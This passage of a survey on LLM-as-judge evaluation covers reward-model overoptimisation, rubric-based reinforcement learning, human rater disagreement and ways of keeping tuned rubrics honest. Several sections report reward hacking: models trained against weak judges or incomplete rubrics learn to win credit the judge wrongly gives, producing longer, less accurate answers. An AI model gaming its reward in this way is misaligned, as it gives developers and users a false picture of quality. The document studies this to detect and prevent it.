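A reward model is a language model that learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers then train a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Gao and colleagues wanted to measure what happens when this training goes too far, but collecting enough human preferences would have been very expensive, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They then trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices to serve as proxies. All of these models were versions of GPT-3, which is now very old.

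Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a chatbot writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

For best-of-n, the gold score followed a simple curve:

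gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original, and α and β are constants for a given proxy. The score starts at zero, peaks at d = α/(2β), and returns to zero at d = α/β, where d is twice its value at the peak and the KL divergence is four times its value there. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it still fit up to 60,000.

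Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, led to better gold scores. Gao and colleagues think the eventual fall in gold scores is mostly extremal Goodhart. Among ordinary answers, for example, longer ones may always be better, so a proxy can learn to reward length without limit. Selection then produces answers far longer than any in the proxy's training data.

Because the gold model is another rater rather than the truth, the experiment is a good analogy for two judges whose scores diverge when one is the target. However, it leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also cites later work that found the same rise and fall when developers trained chatbots directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

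### Training a model on rubric scores

More recently, developers have begun to use rubrics as rewards. The model answers a question, an automated judge checks the answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Training then makes high-reward answers more likely.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this with the small model Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. They compared two training judges, GPT-4o-mini and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers with the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

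With the weaker judge, the training reward rose sharply on both subjects, while the panel's reward improved much less and then levelled off. To see why, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria the judge had just begun to credit, every 25 training steps, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. They also tested the medical models on HealthBench, whose rubrics come from doctors.

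| | Weaker judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Stronger judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medical | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score at its peak | 0.293 (step 200) | 0.319 (step 350) |
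| HealthBench score at the end | 0.277 | 0.316 |

By the end, the medical model trained with the weaker judge had lost a quarter of its earlier HealthBench gain.

The starting rate of 39% could occur even if the model wasn't exploiting the judge. When a noisy judge changes a fail to a pass, the new verdict is more likely than usual to be a mistake, so new credits will contain many errors even if the model has learned nothing. The rise to 65% is better evidence that the model found more of the judge's mistakes, but it could also mean that real improvements became rarer, leaving mistakes as a larger share of the new credits, as in round 3 of the example above. Scores on HealthBench fell, so the answers did get worse by at least one outside measure.

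A fixed difference in strictness doesn't explain such results either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also compares a training judge with a stronger one, notes that a fixed bias moves a judge's whole curve up or down. Such a bias can't make one judge's scores rise while another's fall. A bias that grows during training could, for example if the panel penalized long answers more than people do.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the judges' mistakes into three groups. In 36.0% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer didn't state. In the other 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or a general topic match in place of the specific point. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. Larger models exploited the weaker judge too. For the 14-billion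 and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, the share of wrong new credits also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, much like the two-part scores in the exam-board example. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias and true quality stops improving.

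The panel seems to be a better guide to quality than GPT-4o-mini, but not necessarily than GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. The panel members' macro F1 was 0.03 to 0.07 higher than GPT-4o-mini's, while GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, did about as well as the panel members (0.802 for medicine, against 0.797 to 0.809). So when the panel rejects credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave, it isn't clear which is right.

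### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

A judge can apply a rubric well and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel members compare the original model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the stronger judge. The panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

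The judges without rubrics also rated five aspects of each answer, and its overall quality, from 1 to 7. The trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall. Its answers had become 2.8 times as long.

One likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content, such as a symptom or a disclaimer. These criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation, since they did not retrain the model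 with different weights.

The same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so the reversal must come from the instructions, not from differences in ability. Criterion scores and an overall judgement conflict here too, but training has greatly widened the disagreement. In a fixed set of essays, many will be good on both measures or bad on both, but a model that trains on the criteria can move all its answers towards the kind on which the measures disagree.

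The judges "without rubrics" still received guidance. Their prompt defined each aspect and instructed them to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions are close to a second rubric, one that suits the original model's shorter answers. No people took part in this comparison. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one model per setting, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

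### Translation metrics that mislead together

In machine translation, two automatic metrics can keep agreeing with each other while both come to agree less with human judgments. Some translation systems generate many candidate translations of a sentence and use an automatic metric to choose among them. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, the system scores each candidate against the others, which stand in for a correct translation, and picks the one with the best average score.

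Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, compared metric scores for such translations with human ratings. The metric used to choose the translations overestimated their quality, as expected, but so did other neural metrics, which had played no part in the choice. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) warns that a metric related to the one used for tuning can be just as misleading.

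In the exam-board example, each unshared part belonged to only one group. The translation metrics, however, probably share some errors that people don't make. Selecting translations by one metric then favours those errors, which raises scores on the second metric too. A team that tunes a rubric with one language model and checks it with another faces the same risk. Language models often make the same mistakes, so the check could show an improvement that people wouldn't see.

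Using several metrics can still help if they don't all make the same errors. When Kovacs and colleagues chose translations with a group of metrics, people rated the results higher than translations chosen with a single metric.

### Does a better judge produce a better model?

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the judge that agreed more with the panel before training led to a higher HealthBench score and much less exploitation. It also reduced the loss in overall quality on medical questions, as rated by the judges without rubrics, from 2.26 points to 0.95. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for the related idea that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data.

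But two judges are too few to establish a general rule, and accuracy on ordinary answers may not carry over to the answers a model produces after training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit in only 10.3% of its medical decisions. You couldn't predict from that figure that the panel would later reject most of its new credits.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that better rubrics can help both judging and training. In its method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), a language model writes a rubric for each question after reading eight sample answers. If more than two of the eight meet a criterion, the model splits it into finer ones. One filter removes overlapping criteria, and another removes those that favour answers by a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over answers by a stronger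 one, GPT-4o. The process repeats until a set number of the model's proposals have been rejected.

RRD then sets weights so that similar criteria don't count several times over. The reasoning starts from a limit on how often the judge picks the wrong answer:

probability of a wrong verdict ≤ exp(−S² / 2V)

S is the weighted sum of how strongly each criterion favours better answers, and V is the variance of the criteria's combined errors. Three equally good criteria with independent errors have three times the S²/V of one criterion. Three copies of the same criterion have the same S²/V as one, because S triples but V is multiplied by nine.

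Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics on two collections of paired answers. They used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The other collection, PPE, has about 10,200 pairs with human preferences. The table shows how often each judge chose the answer labeled as better.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
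|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written after reading sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| RRD | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

With GPT-4o, rubrics written after reading sample answers improved accuracy on JudgeBench but lowered it on PPE, so the two measures separated. RRD improved accuracy on both benchmarks, with both judges. Shen and colleagues used the best of four stopping points they tried on the same JudgeBench pairs, which may slightly inflate RRD's JudgeBench result. The other three gave accuracies between 71.4% and 73.1%, so the stopping point hardly affects the comparison with using no rubric. The choice of sample answers mattered more, with JudgeBench accuracy at 62.3% when they all came from GPT-4o.

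Shen and colleagues then used the rubrics to train two small models on 4,000 user prompts. The reward rose by up to 160% for Qwen3-4B and 60% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 10–20% for earlier kinds of rubric. These percentages don't compare quality fairly, because each model's reward comes from its own rubrics, and a rubric that few answers satisfy at first leaves more room for the reward to rise.

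Results on other benchmarks are more informative. Models trained with RRD had the highest overall scores on BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, and did best on the hard part of HealthBench, where Qwen3-4B gained 16.0 points for following instructions, 12.5 for completeness and 5.5 for accuracy. The measures did not separate in these results, since the rubrics that agreed better with human preferences also produced better models.

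However, both benchmarks score answers with their own rubrics, so they may miss the kind of loss that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Their model trained with the stronger judge also improved on HealthBench, yet judges without rubrics still preferred the original model. The gain in accuracy suggests RRD may have avoided some of that loss, but the main results don't include a comparison by people or by judges without rubrics.

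RRD also brought GPT-4o closer to human preferences on PPE without using human labels to write the rubrics. Clarifying the clauses that judges disagreed on, again without human labels, had produced no detectable gain in agreement with people. One possible reason is that RRD's filter relies on GPT-4o usually writing better answers than Llama 3 8B, which is a rough guide to quality that doesn't depend on whether the judges agree.

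## When a judge and people disagree, which of them is wrong?

A rubric edit that lowers a judge's agreement with teachers is a mistake only if the teachers' marks are the better guide to the essays' quality. They often are, but teachers also make errors, read the same rubric differently and change their standards as they mark. The agreement figure can't show whether a disagreement comes from one of these problems or from a mistake by the judge, so someone has to read the disputed essays.

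### Four explanations

Suppose the exam board's judge fails an essay on the criterion "supports the claim with evidence" and a teacher passes it.

| Explanation | What may have happened | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge is wrong | The essay cites a survey, which the judge missed | People who re-mark the essay side with the teacher |
| The human label is wrong | The teacher was tired and mistook an opinion for a survey result | People who re-mark the essay side with the judge |
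| The rubric allows both readings | It doesn't define whether a personal anecdote counts as evidence | Individual teachers would accept either verdict until someone defines the term |
| People are divided | Teachers agree on what counts but not on whether this evidence is strong enough | New teachers keep splitting, even after discussion |

The usual way to find out is adjudication, in which two or more people mark the essay independently, ideally without seeing the judge's verdict, and then settle their differences by discussion. If people are truly divided, though, the settled label hides the division. Another way is to measure how much a held-out teacher disagrees with the others. This is the human floor, and it shows whether the judge disagrees with them more than another teacher would. Later outcomes, such as students' results in a writing course the following year, don't depend on anyone's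 marks for these essays, but many things besides the essays affect them.

*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) found three of these explanations in one set of disputes. The study used BIRD, a public test of how well models turn questions into SQL database queries. BIRD's reference answers are queries written by experts. Four automated judges checked these queries for 106 questions about financial data and between them flagged 65 as wrong.

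Two of the researchers examined all 65 disagreements. In 27 cases the expert's query had a mistake, such as returning the youngest person when the question asked for the oldest. In another 16 the question was ambiguous and several queries were defensible. The judges were wrong in the remaining 22. An independent annotator who didn't know these classifications confirmed 23 of the 27 mistakes. Trusting the experts would have meant counting all 65 disagreements as judge errors. The check can't reveal mistakes that no judge flagged, so the experts may have made more.

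### One judge, two samples

In their main audit, Liu and colleagues examined GPT-4o mini, a judge in daily use that checked queries on a table of telecom customers. Analysts had noticed it rejecting reasonable queries. Two of the researchers labelled 234 queries, mostly ones the judge had flagged, and another 200 chosen at random. The table shows how well this judge and three possible replacements agreed with the researchers' labels, measured by kappa.

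| Judge | 234 queries, mostly flagged by GPT-4o mini | 200 random queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

The first sample makes GPT-4o mini look almost useless, partly because of how the researchers chose the queries. The reported error rates imply that the judge flagged 184 of the 234 queries, and that 148 of those flags were wrong. If the sample had contained only flagged queries, kappa would have been exactly 0 however many flags were right, because the judge's verdict would have been the same every time. Such a sample is useful for finding out why a judge makes mistakes. The random sample, on which agreement was moderate, is a better guide to how the judge does on ordinary work.

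According to the researchers' labels, about two-thirds of the false flags had the same cause. One column of the table contained letter codes, including E and z. The judge treated only A to D as valid and flagged queries whose results contained other codes, although nobody had asked to exclude them.

Editing the prompt largely fixed this error but didn't make the judge reliable. All four changes that Liu and colleagues tried made the judge too lenient instead. The best one removed the preview of the query's results, which contained the codes, and corrected 93 of the 98 false flags of this kind. The share of all good queries that the judge flagged fell from 77% to 7%, but the share of bad queries it passed rose from 14% to 60%. Kappa on the 234 queries rose to 0.37, still well below the kappas of the other three models.

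Liu and colleagues also suggest checking which judge matches the human labels when two judges disagree. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini gave different verdicts on 154 of the 234 queries, and the human labels matched GPT-5.4 mini's verdict on 142 of them. A result that lopsided suggests that one judge is worse. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen disagreed on only 19 queries, and the human labels split 12 to 7 between them, which suggests that those queries were hard to judge. This test relies on the human labels being right. An independent annotator matched those labels with a kappa of 0.85, so they don't seem to be peculiar to the two researchers.

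### How often do doctors disagree?

Doctors often disagree about whether a chatbot's reply to a medical question is good enough. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 doctors on 29,511 cases. Each case paired a chatbot's reply with one criterion, and each doctor decided whether the reply met it. Exactly two doctors judged 94.1% of the cases.

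The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Two doctors would often agree by chance, because 77% of all the verdicts were passes. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out at about 0.37 between two doctors.

Splits like these limit how often any judge can agree with doctors. When two doctors disagree, the judge's verdict can match only one of them. If every case had two doctors, even the best possible judge would differ from about 11% of their verdicts. A rubric edit that reverses the judge's verdict on a split case raises its agreement with one doctor, lowers its agreement with the other, and leaves its overall agreement unchanged.

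Differences between doctors accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, compared with 15.8% for differences between criteria, so the doctors don't divide neatly into strict and lenient ones. Removing the votes of seven outlying doctors changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the other 81.8% to doctors' reactions to particular cases and to randomness in each doctor's judgement. This is probably too high, because their statistical model has no term for the reply itself, so the 81.8% also includes ordinary differences between replies that meet a criterion and replies that don't. Judging by how often doctors split, roughly 60% of the variance comes from doctors disagreeing about the same case.

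Missing information seems to matter more than medical uncertainty. Doctors had separately tagged some of the users' questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

| Kind of uncertainty | Cases | Share on which doctors disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Some of the apparent disagreement among doctors may come from unclear questions that they interpreted differently. But the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained.

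No doctor graded the same case twice, so the data can't show whether two doctors who disagree hold different views or either might have answered differently on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline abnormality, they agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

A judge that agrees only modestly with doctors can still agree with them about as well as they agree with each other. HealthBench's own grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against doctors' verdicts, while doctors scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the topic. Huynh and colleagues' judges matched people far better on chatbot replies where the experts agreed with each other.

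### When more than one rating is defensible

Sometimes a verdict depends on a definition that the rubric leaves out. One published definition of a protest requires at least three people, and another requires at least 50. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026), three models read a note about roughly a dozen people outside a high school who wanted a school board member to resign. All three models counted the gathering as a protest under the first definition and excluded it under the second. If the instructions had asked only whether it was a protest, neither answer would have been wrong.

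The same paper includes a check that needs no human labels. One of its definitions of terrorism is a stricter version of another, so any text that meets the stricter one must also meet the looser one. When a model had accepted a report of an assassination under the stricter definition, it also accepted it under the looser one between 90.4% and 95.5% of the time, depending on the model. In the remaining cases, at least one of the model's two answers must be wrong.

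A single person may also find two ratings reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Most studies use forced choice, which hides the indeterminacy by making raters choose one answer. Raters can instead mark every answer they would accept, and the paper calls these answers a response set.

When raters must pick one answer, their choices can't distinguish an ambiguous rubric from a divided group. Suppose 100 teachers decide whether an essay answers the question, and 40 choose yes and 60 choose no. It could be that 40 firmly believe yes and 60 firmly believe no. It could also be that 80 would accept either answer and split evenly, while the other 20 firmly believe no. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model of how raters choose, forced choices can't reveal which answers raters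 would accept unless the instructions tell them what to do when several seem right.

The way a team collects labels can also change which judge looks best. Suppose 80 of 100 essays have a clear verdict and either verdict is defensible for the other 20. When teachers must choose, they pass those 20. The team compares two judges:

- **Judge A** is right on all 80 clear essays. It also finds both verdicts defensible for the other 20, but it fails them when it must choose.
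- **Judge B** is wrong on 10 of the clear essays, but it passes the other 20, as the teachers do.

With forced choices, A matches the teachers on 80 essays and B on 90, so the team picks B. With response sets, A matches them on all 100 and B on at most 90. A differs from the teachers only in how it settles doubtful essays, and the exam board could set a rule for those.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. The judge chosen by the standard forced-choice method performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen by their own method. In an earlier version of the paper, with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first at spotting toxic comments and Mistral Small ranked second worst when the researchers used forced choices. When they used response sets, Mistral Small ranked first. On one task, though, a common agreement statistic picked the same judge as the practical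 measure did.

These results depend on an assumption about the human raters. The researchers collected response sets from the models but had only forced choices from the raters, who were not asked which other answers they would have accepted. To simulate the raters' response sets, the researchers assumed some probability that a person who chose "no" would also have accepted "yes", and varied it across the range they had found in the models. For the fluency of summaries, that probability ran from about 0.1 to 0.53 depending on the model. The experiment therefore shows only how much the choice of judge could matter under plausible assumptions.

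### Do people keep to one standard?

People don't always agree with themselves. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two annotators labelled examples as annoying or not, including 80 hidden repeats. One annotator gave the same label both times on 61 of the repeats and the other on 67. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for recent papers also rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next, labelled on a different day.

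People can become less accurate as they work, even on simple tasks. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) looks at people who sorted small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Their average accuracy was 94.9%, but for 18 of them it fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. Some of these 18 also failed attention checks, so boredom is a likely cause.

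People also change their standards for better reasons. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) describes how a person's idea of a category, such as spam, can develop while they label examples. When nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart, they gave a page the same label both times in 81.7% of cases on average.

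In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found the same thing in people building automated judges, and named it criteria drift. Nine software practitioners used a tool that suggests criteria, has the user grade some outputs as good or bad, and picks the automated checks that best match those grades. Most of them worked on a prompt for extracting the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

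As they graded, the participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output and reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant was unsure whether to accept names taken from hashtags and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

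A judge can disagree with a person without being faulty, because the person's standards may change during grading. Suppose a teacher at first fails every essay that ignores the opposing view, then relaxes the rule after reading several excellent essays that ignore it. If this changes one verdict in ten, a judge tuned to reproduce the early verdicts perfectly will match only 90% of the later ones. Tuning it to reproduce the later verdicts perfectly would lower its agreement with the early ones to 90%.

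Shankar and colleagues ran a small, qualitative study and didn't measure how much the drift in participants' criteria changed anyone's agreement with a judge. They doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw.

A later study supports part of this. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked experts in nutrition and mathematics teaching, ordinary users and five language models to write criteria for judging chatbot answers. Each wrote criteria after reading only the user's request and again after seeing an answer. The criteria changed, but experts often wrote their fact-based criteria from the request alone, so much of what they cared about didn't depend on seeing an answer.

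The three groups' criteria became more alike after the groups saw the answers, because all of them drew on features in the text. People may have been discovering what they valued or reacting to whatever the chatbot happened to write, and the study can't fully separate the two. A different answer might have led to different criteria. Szymanski and colleagues warn that criteria written this way, especially by language models, could fit the flaws of the answers they came from.

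The idea has also influenced software design. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) criticises evaluation tools that make users state all their criteria in advance, and presents a tool that helps users work out scoring rules from examples.

### Is human judgement the standard or one more measure?

For some qualities, people's judgement seems to be the standard by definition. Whether a sentence sounds natural to native speakers is a fact about native speakers. If most of them find it awkward and a judge rates it as natural, the judge is wrong, and no further evidence could show otherwise. The same goes for whether readers find a story engaging. Shankar and colleagues compare criteria that never fully settle with the work of a court, and cite a legal scholar's argument that a subjective judgement need not be irrational.

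The opposing view is that people's scores are also fallible. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers tended to reward dense answers and answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. A judge that checked the references would agree with these people less and be more useful.

Researchers can test both people and judges on work whose quality has been deliberately varied. *JudgmentBench* (2026) did this with legal tasks, using outputs built to be intermediate, good or excellent. People preferred the output built to be better in 66.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4, scoring with rubrics, awarded more points on average as the intended quality rose (9.4, 9.9 and 10.3) but also deducted more (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0), so its net scores of about 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3 barely separated the three levels. Some outputs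 may not have turned out as good or bad as intended, so preferring the one built to be worse isn't always a human error.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Even if native speakers set the standard for natural prose, one tired speaker's rating can differ from what most speakers think, and a judge may predict the majority opinion better than that rating does. Accepting people as the standard also leaves open which people, and how carefully they should read. Essay marking covers both qualities that anyone can check and qualities that depend on readers' judgment. A teacher who overlooks six spelling mistakes has made an error, but if most careful readers find an argument persuasive, a judge has little ground for overruling them.

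## What keeps a tuned rubric in line with human judgement?

To keep a tuned rubric in line with human judgement, a team can check a second measure before accepting an edit, get fresh labels, repeat the tuning when the work changes, or test whether the judge does as well as a person. Each method prevents a different problem, so no single one is enough. Nearly all of them need human scores that the tuning hasn't used.

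### A floor on a second measure

Suppose the exam board's team has three candidate rubrics. For each one, the team has compared the judge's organisation scores with the experts' scores, and the judge's overall marks with the teachers' marks.

| Rubric | Kappa with expert labels | Tau with teachers' overall marks |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Q | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| R | 0.67 | 0.57 |

If the team looks only at kappa, it picks Q, whose ranking of whole essays agrees least with the teachers' ranking. If it first requires a tau of at least 0.55, that rules out Q, and the team picks R, which has the higher kappa of the two that remain. Choosing R over Q lowers kappa by 0.03 and raises tau by 0.08.

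Averaging the two measures wouldn't give the same protection, because a large gain on one could offset a large loss on the other. For example, a rubric with a kappa of 0.80 and a tau of 0.45 has a slightly higher average than R. The team should also set the floor before it sees the results, since it could otherwise choose a floor of 0.48 and keep Q.

The 0.55 floor is less safe than it looks if the team applies it to the measured tau. With 200 essays, a tau in this range has a standard error of about 0.03 (assuming roughly bell-shaped scores and few ties). A rubric with a true tau of 0.50 then has about a 5% chance of a measured tau of 0.55 or higher, and the chance that at least one such rubric passes grows with each one the team tries.

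A team can fix this by comparing the floor with a lower confidence bound, which is the measured tau minus a margin for chance. The margin has to grow with the number of candidates. For three candidates and a 5% overall risk of error, it is about 2.1 standard errors, or 0.06. The bounds for P and R are then 0.52 and 0.51, so neither rubric passes. With 1,000 essays, P would just pass and R would just fail. R would need about 2,100 essays to pass. A team with only 200 essays could lower the floor to 0.50, so that both P and R pass, and choose R.

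This rule comes from statistics. *Learn then Test* (2021) shows that if the bounds hold for all candidates at once, any candidate whose bound meets the limit is safe to choose. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) applies this to prompts by first discarding those whose bound doesn't meet the limit, then choosing among the rest by some other measure.

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) used such a rule in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* for judges that block malicious requests to a chatbot. A prompt qualified only if the upper bound on its share of missed attacks was below a limit, and the program chose the qualifying prompt that let through the most harmless requests. Whenever a prompt qualified, it stayed within the limit on new data. GEPA, which had no such limit, produced prompts that missed 33% and 40% of attacks on one of the datasets.

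The safety requirement can rule out every available prompt. When the program chose from a fixed pool of 20 prompts, none qualified in four of the twelve prompt-injection settings. Small test sets make this more likely. With 20 candidates, a 10% limit and a 10% overall risk of error, even a prompt that missed nothing would need 51 test attacks to qualify, compared with 22 for a single prompt chosen in advance. Strict limits can also make a judge less useful. For one judge, tightening the limit from 20% to 10% cut the share of harmless requests it let through from 86% to 58%.

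### When the second measure becomes a target

If the team repeatedly edits the rubric based on tau, it is tuning on tau as well. After enough rounds, the rubric may pass because it suits the particular essays used to compute tau.

One answer is to limit what the editor learns from each check. Jawad and colleagues did this with a reusable holdout. For each new prompt, their program first calculates a cautious estimate from the training data and rejects the prompt if that estimate is too high. Otherwise, it checks the protected data. If the protected data support the training estimate, the program reports only that estimate. If they don't, it reports a rounded figure and uses up part of a fixed budget. The search stops when the budget runs out.

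This protects against luck, but tuning still favours edits that raise the second measure. If the teachers overrate long essays, a rubric that rewards length will raise tau, even on new essays. The team therefore needs evidence that never influences the edits, such as a careful reading of the essays on which the final judge and the teachers disagree most.

### Auditing more than agreement

The second measure can also be something other than agreement. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, audited rubrics on four properties:

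- **Structure:** whether each criterion is clear, covers one thing and can be checked from the response.
- **Reliability:** mainly whether different judges agree when they use the rubric.
- **Preference fit:** among other things, how often a judge using the rubric picks the response that people preferred.
- **Robustness:** how hard it is to get a high score without deserving it.

A vague rubric can do badly on the last of these. If it asks only for answers that are "helpful, factual, and clear", a judge may reward a fluent reply that promises customers 60 days to return electronics when the shop's policy allows 30.

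To measure robustness, Roy and colleagues had one model write 500 responses per criterion, each meant to score high while violating the criterion's purpose. A second model scored them, and a third decided, without seeing the scores, which ones were exploits. The fool rate is the share of attempts that were exploits and scored at least 7 out of 10. The table shows averages over four collections of human preferences.

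| Source of rubric | Structure (out of 5) | Alpha among judges | Matches human preference | Fool rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 68.7% | 29.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.513 | 68.2% | 50.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.358 | 68.1% | 43.9% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 68.2% | 33.0% |
| Roy and colleagues, before repair | 4.21 | 0.531 | 65.0% | 46.4% |

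They conclude that no unrepaired source was reliable, good at predicting preferences and robust all at once. Auto-Rubric was the hardest to fool, but judges using it agreed least. How firm the conclusion is depends on the threshold set for each quality. AgentEval had the highest alpha, the second-lowest fool rate and a preference score within half a point of the best, but a third of the attacks still succeeded and its four criteria are very general.

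The repairs show the effect of a floor on alpha. When the program rewrote criteria only to lower the fool rate, the rate fell from 46.4% to 29.9%, but alpha fell from 0.531 to 0.488. When it also rejected any rewrite that lowered alpha on the development data, the fool rate fell to 36.0% and alpha only to 0.519. The floor therefore preserved most of the reliability but made the gain in robustness smaller. Alpha still fell slightly, which can happen when the floor applies to an estimate of alpha.

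Neither version matched human preferences any better (64.9% and 64.8%). A different repair, which dropped criteria that didn't usually favour the response people preferred, raised that figure to 68.6% but lowered alpha to 0.499. The fool rates are approximate, because when the third model labelled something an exploit, a majority of three human annotators agreed 72.7% of the time.

### Labels from later outcomes

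All these checks use up human scores, which are expensive and go out of date. Even a few scores might help settle clauses that judges read differently. *Agreement Without Alignment* clarified such clauses without human scores, which made judges agree more with one another but not more with people. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) instead took labels from what later happened to the work. At Meta, its judges assessed code changes written by AI agents. The label was whether the code passed tests that the judge couldn't see or, in a second experiment, whether Meta adopted or abandoned the change.

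The program rewrites the judge's prompt for up to five rounds. Each new reason to fail a change must come with a new reason to pass one, which is meant to stop the judge from becoming steadily stricter, as the "critical stance" judge did. The program uses a separate validation split to choose which version to keep. It may remove doubtful labels from the training data but never from this split, so it can't make the final choice easier by removing them.

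With test results as labels, agreement on 85 held-out tasks rose from 0.36 to 0.60, measured by Scott's pi, which resembles kappa but estimates chance agreement from both sets of verdicts pooled. The judge caught 64% of failures, up from 50%, and passed 95% of the good code, up from 89%. Moving the old judge's pass mark couldn't have achieved this, since the best pass mark for the test tasks gave only 0.42. However, there were only 13 failures among the tasks, and there was no comparison run without the pairing rule, so it isn't clear how much that rule helped.

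The second experiment updated a judge originally tuned on changes from an older version of the agent's workflow. The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the outcome on changes not used for tuning or selection.

| Changes | Old judge correct | New judge correct | Scott's pi, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 recent | 10 | 13 | 0.16 → 0.51 |
| 16 older | 12 | 8 | 0.50 → −0.02 |

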